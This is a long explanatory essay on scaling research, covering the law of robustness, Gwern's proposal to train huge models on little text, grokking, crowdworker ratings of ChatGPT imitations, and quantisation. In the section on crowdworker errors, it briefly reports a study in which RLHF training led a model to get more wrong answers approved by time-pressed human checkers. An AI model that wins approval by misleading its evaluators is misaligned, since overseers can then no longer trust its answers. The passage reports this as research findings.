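A function can fit the training data smoothly without capturing any general rule. To show that their bound is close to the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump at each training example, with a height equal to that example's label, and outputs zero everywhere else. It needs d + 1 parameters per example, d for the position and one for the label, so it uses almost exactly the nd parameters that the law requires. But it only memorises the training data. In high dimensions a typical new example lies far from all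 the training examples, so the function would output zero for it. The theorem alone therefore can't support the strongest claim about parameters, that larger networks find better general rules. That claim also needs a reason why training should find a smooth function that is right between the examples. Belkin and colleagues suggest a preference for small weights, but that preference is a property of the training method and the problem.

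The Lipschitz constant also measures only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and be almost flat on average, with its steep slopes confined to tiny regions. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues largely remove this weakness for classifiers. They measure the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and prove that a classifier that fits noisy data needs about nd parameters to keep that distance large. In their tests on MNIST and on small colour photographs, wider networks had larger distances and better accuracy on new images. But their theory assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. For inputs from a different source, they cite one theoretical result in favour of overparameterised models and two against.

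Smoothness is less clearly desirable for text. Adding "not" to a contract clause is a tiny edit that should reverse the model's answer, while paraphrasing the whole clause should leave the answer unchanged. A model can represent words as points in space and be smooth there, but someone would have to show that nearby points have nearly the same meaning. Von Berg and colleagues also point out that self-attention, the step in which a transformer reads its context, in general has no finite Lipschitz constant.

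The factor d, which makes the law so demanding, also depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and could prove a bound of only about √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data. In the worked example, a million parameters would then be enough to bring the bound down to 1. Peter recovers the full √(nd/p) for a wider class of data than Bubeck and Sellke covered, if the parameter count, with its logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. These results don't establish that text belongs to such a class.

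### Language models see too much text to fit it exactly

The law applies only to models that fit their data below the noise level. Von Berg and colleagues write that language models do this because they have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. The figures for pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, contradict this. The noise level corresponds to E in Hoffmann's formula, the loss of 1.69 that comes from the unpredictability of text. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is well above that, and its training loss would be only slightly lower, so it did not fit its data below the noise level.

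Newer small models are even further from fitting their text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. They trained small transformers on random data and found that these could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 29 billion bits. If each token carries 1.69 units of unpredictability, or about 2.4 bits, its training text contains some 37 trillion bits of noise, over a thousand times as much as the model can store. Peter also proves that fitting below the noise level takes roughly as many parameters as examples even if the fit is jagged, so this model has too few parameters to fit its text that closely, smoothly or not.

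The same shortage of parameters explains why double descent rarely appears in language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that large scaling studies, including Kaplan's and Hoffmann's, generally show no peak in test loss, and suggests that common training practices such as early stopping suppress it. Researchers can produce the peak by using a very small dataset. Morris and colleagues saw double descent when the data began to exceed the model's capacity in bits. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025), it appeared in models trained on about 302,000 tokens, but only after about 21 passes through the data.

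The law could matter more in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. A developer who trains a 70-billion-parameter model on the same ten thousand expert answers many times may well fit them exactly, including the mistakes. The law would also be relevant to the extremely overparameterised models that Gwern proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), comparing them with the human brain, which is loosely estimated to have 100 trillion parameters.

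### Robustness in real language models

Mathematicians have kept extending the law. Peter reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the original conjecture for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor and for a common family of networks. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists a version by Das and colleagues that covers many other measures of error, including common ones for classification. Direct testing on language models has progressed less than the theory.

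The nearest attempt is *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhang and Liu develop their own theory of in-context learning. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they derive that the shift in tasks the model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the width of its attention heads. In simulations the exponent was 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. But head width is only one part of a model's size, and for 21 real models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters they report only qualitative agreement with the theory.

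Other experiments test how well models cope with altered input, and the effect of size depends on the alteration. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupted the reasoning steps given to models. When the corruption was an arithmetic error, robustness rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 in those above 500 billion parameters, but the other four kinds of corruption showed different trends. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reworded the prompts given to ten models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters and found no such advantage for larger models. When models judged whether a text was positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst wording was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large. That range of sizes is narrow, and the models came from different developers, so differences in training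 could easily hide an effect of size. But *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also found no steady improvement with size within model families. When users claimed authority and pressed for an answer that the evidence did not support, several mid-sized models did worse than smaller ones.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) separates the effects of size and training more cleanly by testing models of many sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Without special safety training, larger models were sometimes but not always harder to fool with text that a program had optimised to cause mistakes. When the researchers trained the models on such attacks, larger models learned a defence from fewer examples, and their defence more often worked against a new kind of attack.

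## Gwern's proposal to train far larger models on far less text

Gwern suspects that language models are too small to be robust, as Bubeck and Sellke suspected of image models. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern argues that ordinary training leaves models with memorised shortcuts, and that a far larger model trained on far less text might learn general rules instead. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and rates it "unlikely".

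### From memorised shortcuts to a general rule

Gwern describes training as a walk through a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the model's parameters and its height is the loss. Training moves downhill in small steps and tends to stop in the nearest valley. Gwern argues that in this valley, today's models rely on a mixture of memorised passages and statistical shortcuts. The shortcuts work on new text of the same kind, so the test loss looks good. They fail on less familiar problems because they differ from the rule behind the text, and the valley that contains that rule may be too far away to reach in small downhill steps.

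Gwern expects enormous size to give training a path between solutions, because the many parameter settings with which an overparameterised model can fit its data tend to form long, connected regions of low loss. A high learning rate (the step size η) keeps the model moving through them. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes the "catapult effect" behind the proposal's name. With large steps, the loss first rises sharply, and training then settles in a flatter valley, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Memorised details depend on many precise parameter values, so large steps should keep erasing them, while a simple rule could survive. Gwern would alternate high and low learning rates so that the model leaves one valley and then settles into a better one.

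Gwern's proposal nearly reverses current practice. He wants a dense model that is deep rather than wide, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion. It would train on about 100 million words, filtered to remove repetition and maximise variety. That is roughly 130 million tokens, or one token for every 770,000 parameters in a 100-trillion-parameter model, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The 100 trillion figure is a guess. Gwern puts GPT-4 at about 1 trillion parameters and notes that the networks in grokking experiments are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their tasks seem to need.

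During training, the loss would spike and fall with each cycle, and for a long time the model would make no progress on truly new problems. Then, if Gwern is right, it would improve on many tasks at once. Developers could afterwards prune it to a much smaller size, because a general rule takes up less room than the memorised material it replaces. On this view, a model needs an enormous parameter count to find good rules but not to store them.

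### Grokking on a table of remainders

The main evidence that a network can move from memorising to a rule is grokking, the delayed jump in performance mentioned earlier. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. In this system, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 50 × 2 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and was tested on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 comes after 3.

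After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training examples right. It showed almost no ability on the half of the examples held out of training until about 100,000 steps, and neared perfect accuracy on them only at around a million. It had about 400,000 parameters, or 86 for each training example.

Weight decay, the standard way to push parameters towards smaller values, is the usual explanation for this jump, although grokking can also happen without it, only very late. Power and colleagues had turned it off in the million-step run. In a related test, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed.

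The effect also depends on the task and the training settings. Power and colleagues had to keep the learning rate within one order of magnitude, and the delay mostly disappeared with more training examples. On the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even when it saw 95% of the table. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that on addition modulo 97, grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay. On multiplication modulo 97, where generalisation took 97 times as many steps as memorisation, the method in *Grokfast* (2024) cut the number of steps about fourteenfold by amplifying the slowly changing part of the training signal.

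*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason for the switch. A network can contain both a memorising mechanism and a rule-following one. Memorising more examples takes larger parameter values, while a rule needs values of the same size however many examples it covers. Past a certain number of examples, the rule gives the same answers with smaller values, so weight decay, which penalises large values, gradually shifts the network towards it.

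Larger networks need fewer examples to make this switch. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different widths on addition modulo 113. A network of width 64 needed 3,000 examples to get nearly all unseen sums right, and one of width 32 needed 4,000. When the researchers added a second task that was pure memorisation, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it learned to add.

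That last result is the best experimental support for Gwern's view of size, since ordinary pretraining also mixes rules with a huge number of arbitrary facts. But Huang and colleagues found that the rule emerged sooner when they kept memorisation and generalisation in separate parts of the network. A developer might therefore get a similar benefit without the extra parameters by removing the facts or storing them elsewhere, much as Karpathy expected.

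### From arithmetic to language

Language models are usually trained on each passage about once, so they never memorise all their training text, as the division network had when it started to improve. Gwern thinks it would be impossibly expensive to train a model like GPT-3 until it had memorised its full training text, and then keep going.

The small amount of text makes the attempt more plausible, because one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model over 130 million tokens would take only about 13% of Chinchilla's compute. But the number of passes needed is unknown. The division run made about 110,000, assuming the usual batches of 512 examples, and that many passes here would take nearly 15,000 times Chinchilla's compute. The parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, ten times the memory of the largest of Nvidia's newer racks. Goedecke quotes an estimate from the AI model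 Fable that the run would cost $3 billion to $10 billion. He adds that it would look like a failure for weeks or months, so a company would need the nerve to keep paying.

Something like grokking may already happen in normal pretraining. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable. Scores on mathematics, code and other subjects typically began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and harder material took longer. Different groups of problems improved at different times, so there was no single jump.

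Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before testing it, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone caused the gains. They ran a cleaner test on models of 35 to 130 million parameters. Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and they sorted the items by whether the crucial phrase appeared word for word in the training text. In five areas of grammar, accuracy generally reached 80% on familiar phrases before it did on unfamiliar ones. A sixth area showed no delay. The runs covered only about 200 million tokens, so this is a short lag early in training, much less than the late leap Gwern hopes for.

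Goedecke points out that grokking is hard to tell from ordinary generalisation in such data, and thinks Gwern is really claiming that at least one more giant leap is possible. In division modulo 97, the network had an exact, compact rule to find. Goedecke calls it an open question whether language has rules that deep, but thinks it probably does, because its structure reflects that of the world and of human minds. Even so, much specialist knowledge is arbitrary, such as the filing deadlines in a tax code, which a model could not derive from any general rule.

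### The comparison with the brain

Gwern expects another leap because people seem to have made it. People have brains of perhaps 100 trillion "parameters" and, as Gwern notes, learn from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. They also forget most of what they read, yet cope well with unfamiliar problems. Gwern compares language models to savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised whole books but could not explain many common proverbs. In Gwern's account, most brains trade memory for better general rules.

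One common objection is that children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which together carry far more data than text. Gwern replies that most of this input is predictable, and that deaf or blind people often reason normally. Another common objection is that children choose what to learn from. Gwern replies that they often choose badly, for instance by watching the same video hundreds of times.

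A more damaging objection is that the brain may use its parameters inefficiently, in which case its size is no guide to how many an artificial model needs. Biology limits the brain's design, its data are poorly curated, and its learning method may be worse than the one used for artificial networks. Gwern even quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggesting that GPT-4 might have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Image and audio models already rival people at many tasks with a few billion parameters, and by early 2024 language models with 7 billion parameters were outperforming GPT-3.

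Gwern concedes that GPT-3 seems to know more than its size would suggest if a brain is a thousand times larger, and that children can recover remarkably well after losing half the brain. Gwern explains this by saying that the brain's extra capacity is useful mainly while it is still learning. That would account for both facts, but so would plain inefficiency. Goedecke drops the comparison with brains and still finds the case for trying the experiment compelling.

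### Experiments with little text

Gwern found essentially no research on training language models above 10 trillion parameters. Several groups have tried parts of the proposal on much smaller models, and Gwern cites two of these projects as consistent with it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by raising weight decay to about thirty times its usual value. With the same amount of text, the loss then fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as Gwern would expect.

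But the gains run out quickly. With N in billions of parameters, the fitted curve is:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

On this curve, the loss at 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of its limit, so a 100-trillion-parameter model would do only slightly better. Gwern is in effect betting that the curve stops holding at sizes far beyond those Kim and colleagues tried.

Combining the predictions of separately trained models, known as ensembling, helped more than enlarging one model. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. These results count against part of Gwern's reasoning. Gwern argues that if ordinary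 training traps models in the same region, they should make similar errors and combining them should help little.

Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble with 2.4 billion parameters in total into a single model of 300 million. The small model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained directly. This fits Gwern's idea that a small model can hold what a larger system learned. But they also distilled one 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size, using the original text plus text that the first model had generated. The student roughly matched the limit of 3.43, so better training achieved a loss that the curve had predicted only for enormous models.

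The NanoGPT Slowrun, a challenge organised by the company Q Labs, comes closer to Gwern's recipe. It allows 100 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, March 2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model in five runs, with 960 passes over the text in all. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two passes, moved weight decay in the opposite direction, and saved a copy of the model after each cycle, producing 480 copies. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the output probabilities of the one before. The copies' combined predictions were as good as those of a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text.

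This setup used cyclical learning rates, strong weight decay and hundreds of passes, but it produced no sudden jump. Going from 256 passes to 960 lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987. When Mandal and colleagues continued a single run for very many cycles, the model drifted away from good solutions and the later copies got worse. Gwern predicts that the later copies would get better, at least for a large enough model.

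Goedecke mentions two further pieces of contrary evidence. BabyLM, an annual contest to train a strong model on a very small text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation. A study that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data found no big jump either. That description fits Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, covers models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on up to 900 billion tokens. They found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further repetition helped less and less. They were studying how best to allocate a compute budget, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when training continues far beyond memorisation.

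Goedecke expects Gwern to reply that all these models were too small to memorise enough of their text, and perhaps did not train for long enough. The Slowrun model was probably large enough. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a 1.8-billion-parameter model can store about 6.5 billion bits. If each token carries about 2.4 bits of unpredictable detail, 100 million tokens contain 0.24 billion bits, and the model could store 27 times that much. Gwern could still answer that a model needs far more spare capacity than this.

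| Experiment or proposal | Largest single model | Training data | Parameters per token or equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 400,000 | 4,656 equations | 86 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 7 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 100 million tokens | 18 |
| *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* | 10 to 100 trillion | about 130 million tokens | 77,000 to 770,000 |

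Even the 9-billion-parameter model was less than a thousandth the size of a 10-trillion-parameter one. These experiments make a jump at small sizes look unlikely, but they cannot rule one out at Gwern's scale. The 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk said xAI was training would not settle the question either, unless xAI trained it only on a small text and for very many passes.

### Why benchmarks might mislead, and what copies would lack

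Gwern argues that common benchmarks consist mostly of familiar, easy questions, on which memorised shortcuts work best. A catapulted model would have forgotten many facts, so it could score worse on these tests even if it handled unfamiliar problems better. Kim and Mandal's teams would probably have missed such an advantage, because they measured loss on familiar kinds of text and accuracy on fairly easy benchmark questions.

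Gwern therefore suggests a cheaper trial on arithmetic. A researcher would pick the hardest 0.1% of problems for an existing model, train small models with many different recipes, and look for one that reduces errors on those problems faster as training scales up. An average over all problems could hide the improvement, since a model that had almost learned true arithmetic might still score below one that had memorised more answers. The researcher would then inspect the network to check that it contained a real arithmetic procedure. A clear failure would count against the idea without anyone building a giant model. Without such a test, a supporter can explain away almost any negative result by saying that the model was too small, the training too short or the benchmark wrong.

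Gwern also expects that if competitors distilled a cheap copy from the answers of an expensive model that had been catapulted, the copy would learn the answers but not the general rules behind them. Heavy ordinary training might even let the copy win on many benchmarks, but Gwern expects that users would still prefer the original because the copy would be less reliable, make more things up and write more blandly.

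This prediction assumes that catapulting works. Gwern thought the copies of 2024 were not much worse than their originals and had the same weaknesses, so the essay is not evidence that today's small models have such a gap. Kim's distilled model also kept most of its teacher's advantage, though only on the kind of text both had trained on, where Gwern would expect a copy to do well.

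## Imitations of ChatGPT that persuaded crowdworkers in 2023

By the spring of 2023, copies of ChatGPT were common. Developers made them by fine-tuning small models with public weights, such as Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that their copy had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry expected closed models to lose their advantage soon. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley tested that expectation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated the team's own copies about as good as ChatGPT, but benchmarks showed that these copies had gained almost nothing in knowledge, coding or problem solving.

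The team started from three base models, which had only been pretrained: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Most of the imitation text came from about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The team added about 27,000 answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The requests ranged from market analysis to the history of an invented elven city. The training sets contained between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Because OpenAI did not reveal ChatGPT's output probabilities, the copies could learn only from its text.

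### Ratings and test scores

Seventy-one Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared answers to 255 requests. Each comparison showed two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation, and workers picked the better one or called them equal. The majority view of three workers decided each comparison. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

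The 70% figure includes ties, so a copy exactly as good as ChatGPT could also have reached it, for example if the workers had called 40% of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly. Still, rough parity would have been remarkable for models this small. GPT-4, which the team also used as a judge, showed the same trends with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

The team then ran three benchmarks: MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. On all three, the copies trained on the broad mixture did no better than their base models, and some did worse. Adding more imitation text did not improve the scores, and the workers' ratings levelled off quickly as the amount of text grew.

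The team had removed programming requests from the human comparison because crowdworkers could not check them reliably, so the HumanEval result does not contradict the workers' judgments. The human and benchmark evaluations conflict most clearly on factual knowledge.

The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for a copy trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after training on only 20 million tokens. The copies also became less toxic and learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT did.

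### An answer with the right form and the wrong content

One example in the paper is the question of how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, and both improve the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions. REINFORCE runs the policy through a whole attempt, adds up the reward, and makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Luck affects the total, so this signal is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. They remove much of the noise by adjusting the policy, now called the actor, according to whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

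ChatGPT's answer included this point. The copy's answer had the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that began with "Overall". But its list was wrong:

- It claimed that REINFORCE uses "a separate critic for each action", but standard REINFORCE has no critic.
- It gave REINFORCE a separate actor for each action as well, although the method has a single policy.
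- It said that actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor simultaneously, although these are the same thing.
- It said that REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate to choose actions, but again there is no critic.

Gudibande and colleagues chose this answer as an illustration, so it does not show how often the copies failed this badly. Anyone who had taken a course in reinforcement learning would reject the first item at once. The only clue for other readers was that the answer's opening sentence equates the actor with the policy, while the third item treats them as two things. They would have to read slowly to notice this, and they still would not know the correct answer.

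### Why crowdworkers missed such errors

The workers had little reason to read the answers slowly. The team had selected them for their record on earlier tasks, not for specialist knowledge, and asked them which answer was better overall.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured how much errors matter to crowdworkers by deliberately including them in answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions and corrected these by hand. Some versions were short, some had language mistakes and some made false claims, such as the advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. Wu and Aji converted the choices of 377 crowdworkers into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. Correct answers of about 100 words got the highest rating, 1,091. Adding about three major factual errors lowered the rating by 66 points, while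 cutting the length to about 50 words lowered it by 121. The crowdworkers therefore rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by 1,025 to 970, which corresponds to preferring the false answer about 58% of the time. A group of 20 graduates who judged a sample of the pairs rated the short correct answers higher, by 1,029 to 892.

A confident tone also makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those from their own careful check. The workers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. In a related test, factual errors lowered the overall scores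 workers gave much less than a refusal to answer did.

Imitation training therefore improved the qualities that raters noticed most. The copies stayed on task, while the base models often failed to follow a request at all. The raters were right to reward this improvement, since form is much of what a user wants from a product slogan or a bedtime story. The ratings misled people who took them as evidence that the copies had ChatGPT's knowledge.

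Too little time to check answers can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They compared the model before and after RLHF, training that rewards answers people are likely to prefer. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model was no better at either.

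Style can also lift cheaper models on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adjusted this ranking for the length and formatting of answers. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose. Length mattered most, but longer answers may also be more thorough, so the adjustment could remove some real quality along with the style. The preference for style has persisted. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of votes.

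### Narrow imitation and larger base models

Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues aimed it at a single task. They took ten sample questions from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with short answers. LLaMA models trained only on this set improved on the benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Imitation text | Score of the 7-billion model | Score of the 13-billion model |
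|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and ChatGPT, and 5 points of the 14-point gap for the smaller model. Broad imitation widened both gaps.

The 6,000 generated questions probably contained few of the test answers, so the models must have learned many of them in pretraining. The narrow set may mainly have taught the models to answer in the required form, since the benchmark counts only exact matches with a short reference answer. The team suspected that the conversational text used for broad imitation clashed with the test format. That may explain part of the smaller model's drop from 17 to 10, so the drop does not prove that the model forgot anything.

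Gudibande and colleagues share the view of John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and learns to draw on it in fine-tuning. If so, imitating a stronger model can do harm, because training a small model on answers that contain facts it never learned teaches it to guess confidently when it does not know the answer.

Benchmark scores and ratings both improved steadily as the base model got larger. The team therefore advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation text. The advantage of a larger base model is less clear for a single task. In the table, narrow imitation brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 22, above the 20 of a base model nearly twice its size.

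### Whether the number of parameters made the difference

These results do not isolate the effect of parameter count. In a footnote, Gudibande and colleagues say they used size as a proxy for the quality of the base model, which better training text or a better design could also improve. GPT-2 was four years older than LLaMA and had trained on far less text, so the gap between them could have several causes. The comparison between the two LLaMA models is cleaner. The larger one leads by 3 to 5 points in every row of the table, but the questions test factual knowledge. Its lead is therefore evidence that more parameters store more facts, but little evidence about whether they find better general rules. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's size, so outsiders could not attribute its lead to parameters either.

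The team also used very little imitation text, about a thousandth of what developers use in pretraining by its own estimate. It thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far more diverse imitation set, closer to the scale of pretraining. The experiment therefore tested imitation with little data and did not establish how much a 13-billion-parameter model could learn from a stronger one.

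Later experiments kept the teacher's text fixed and changed the student. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3 family the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let them finish it. On average, the model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and the one with 4 billion 91.9%. The larger model could make use of more of the demonstrations, though it might also have solved more problems without help.

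In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K3 explain 40,000 chemical reactions, giving it the product of each. They then trained two student models on the same explanations to predict the products. Accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% for the 8-billion-parameter student and from 26.3% to 79.0% for the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger student beat Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% at predicting the products without special training. This was partly because the dataset often omits a reagent, in which case Kimi K3 typically concluded that no reaction would occur. The two students came from different generations of Qwen models with different pretraining, so, as with GPT-2 and LLaMA, the difference between them can't be attributed to size alone.

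### Distillation at a much larger scale

Developers now distil from far more text than the roughly 87,000 examples in the Berkeley mixture. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, mainly to copy skills in reasoning, coding and tool use. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* notes that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that distillation caused it. Controlled comparisons show gains in substance as well as imitation of style. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that six models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.0% on reasoning tasks, while similar models without that training averaged 85.7%. R1 wrote more on problems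 that took people longer, but the distilled models followed this pattern less closely than the comparison models did. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) suggests that R1's way of reasoning is more effective, so copying its style may be useful in itself. In the chemistry experiment, Kimi K3's explanations rarely went back to reconsider a step, and the smaller student adopted this single-pass style. When Aneesh and colleagues told this student that its answer was wrong, it abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers, compared with 3 to 6% when they only asked it to review them.

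## Quantised and pruned models that keep their scores and lose other abilities

Quantisation and pruning alter only the weights of a finished model, so researchers can give the original and the altered copy the same questions and see which abilities the alteration damaged. The results are evidence about whether a model needs all its parameters once it has learned. Gaps between a distilled student and its teacher are harder to explain, because the two may differ in training text and design as well as in size.

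### Rounding the weights

In its simplest form, quantisation divides every weight by a step size Δ and rounds the result to a whole number:

Δ = max|W| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

W_Q = round(W / Δ)

W is a table of weights, max|W| is the largest absolute value in it, and N is the number of bits. When the model runs, the software multiplies the whole numbers by Δ to get approximate weights back.

When the weights 0.7, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.02 are quantised to 4 bits, the step is the largest weight divided by 2³ − 1, which is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by the step gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and 0.2, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying by the step then gives restored weights of 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The largest weight is unchanged, but the smallest has become 0. At 8 bits the divisor would be 127 and the step about 0.0055, so all four would stay close to their original values.

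One unusually large weight can make the rounding of the others much less accurate. If the same table also contained a weight of 7, the step would be 1, and the four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Engineers therefore use a separate step for each column, or for each group of about 128 weights. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, rounded a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits in both ways. The model lost 8.8% of its score on a multilingual mathematics test with one step per column, and 2.9% with one step per group.

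### What raters noticed and tests did not

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested four of its models, with 8 to 103 billion parameters. The automatic tests covered translated MMLU questions, mathematics, translation, and whether the model replied in the right language. For the largest model, native-level speakers also compared answers from the 16-bit original with answers from its quantised copies, without knowing which was which. The answers were to two sets of 150 prompts, a difficult one that Cohere had written and an easier public one called Dolly.

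On automatic tests, the 4-bit copy of the 103-billion-parameter model scored 0.3% lower than the original in French and 1.7% lower in Japanese. On difficult prompts, human raters reported drops of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese.

These percentages measure different things. The automatic figure is the relative change in a test score, averaged over the tests, so a drop from 50 points to 49 counts as 2%. The human figure comes from the win rate, the share of comparisons that the quantised copy won:

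human change = (win rate − 50) / 50

In Japanese the copy won 42.0% of the comparisons, and the human figure of −16% is that win rate relative to an even split of 50%. In French it won 41.7%. A win rate measures how often raters preferred the original, but not by how much. If every answer from the copy were very slightly worse and the raters always noticed, the copy would win no comparisons and the human figure would be −100%. The −16% therefore doesn't mean that the damage in Japanese was nine times as large as the tests had shown.

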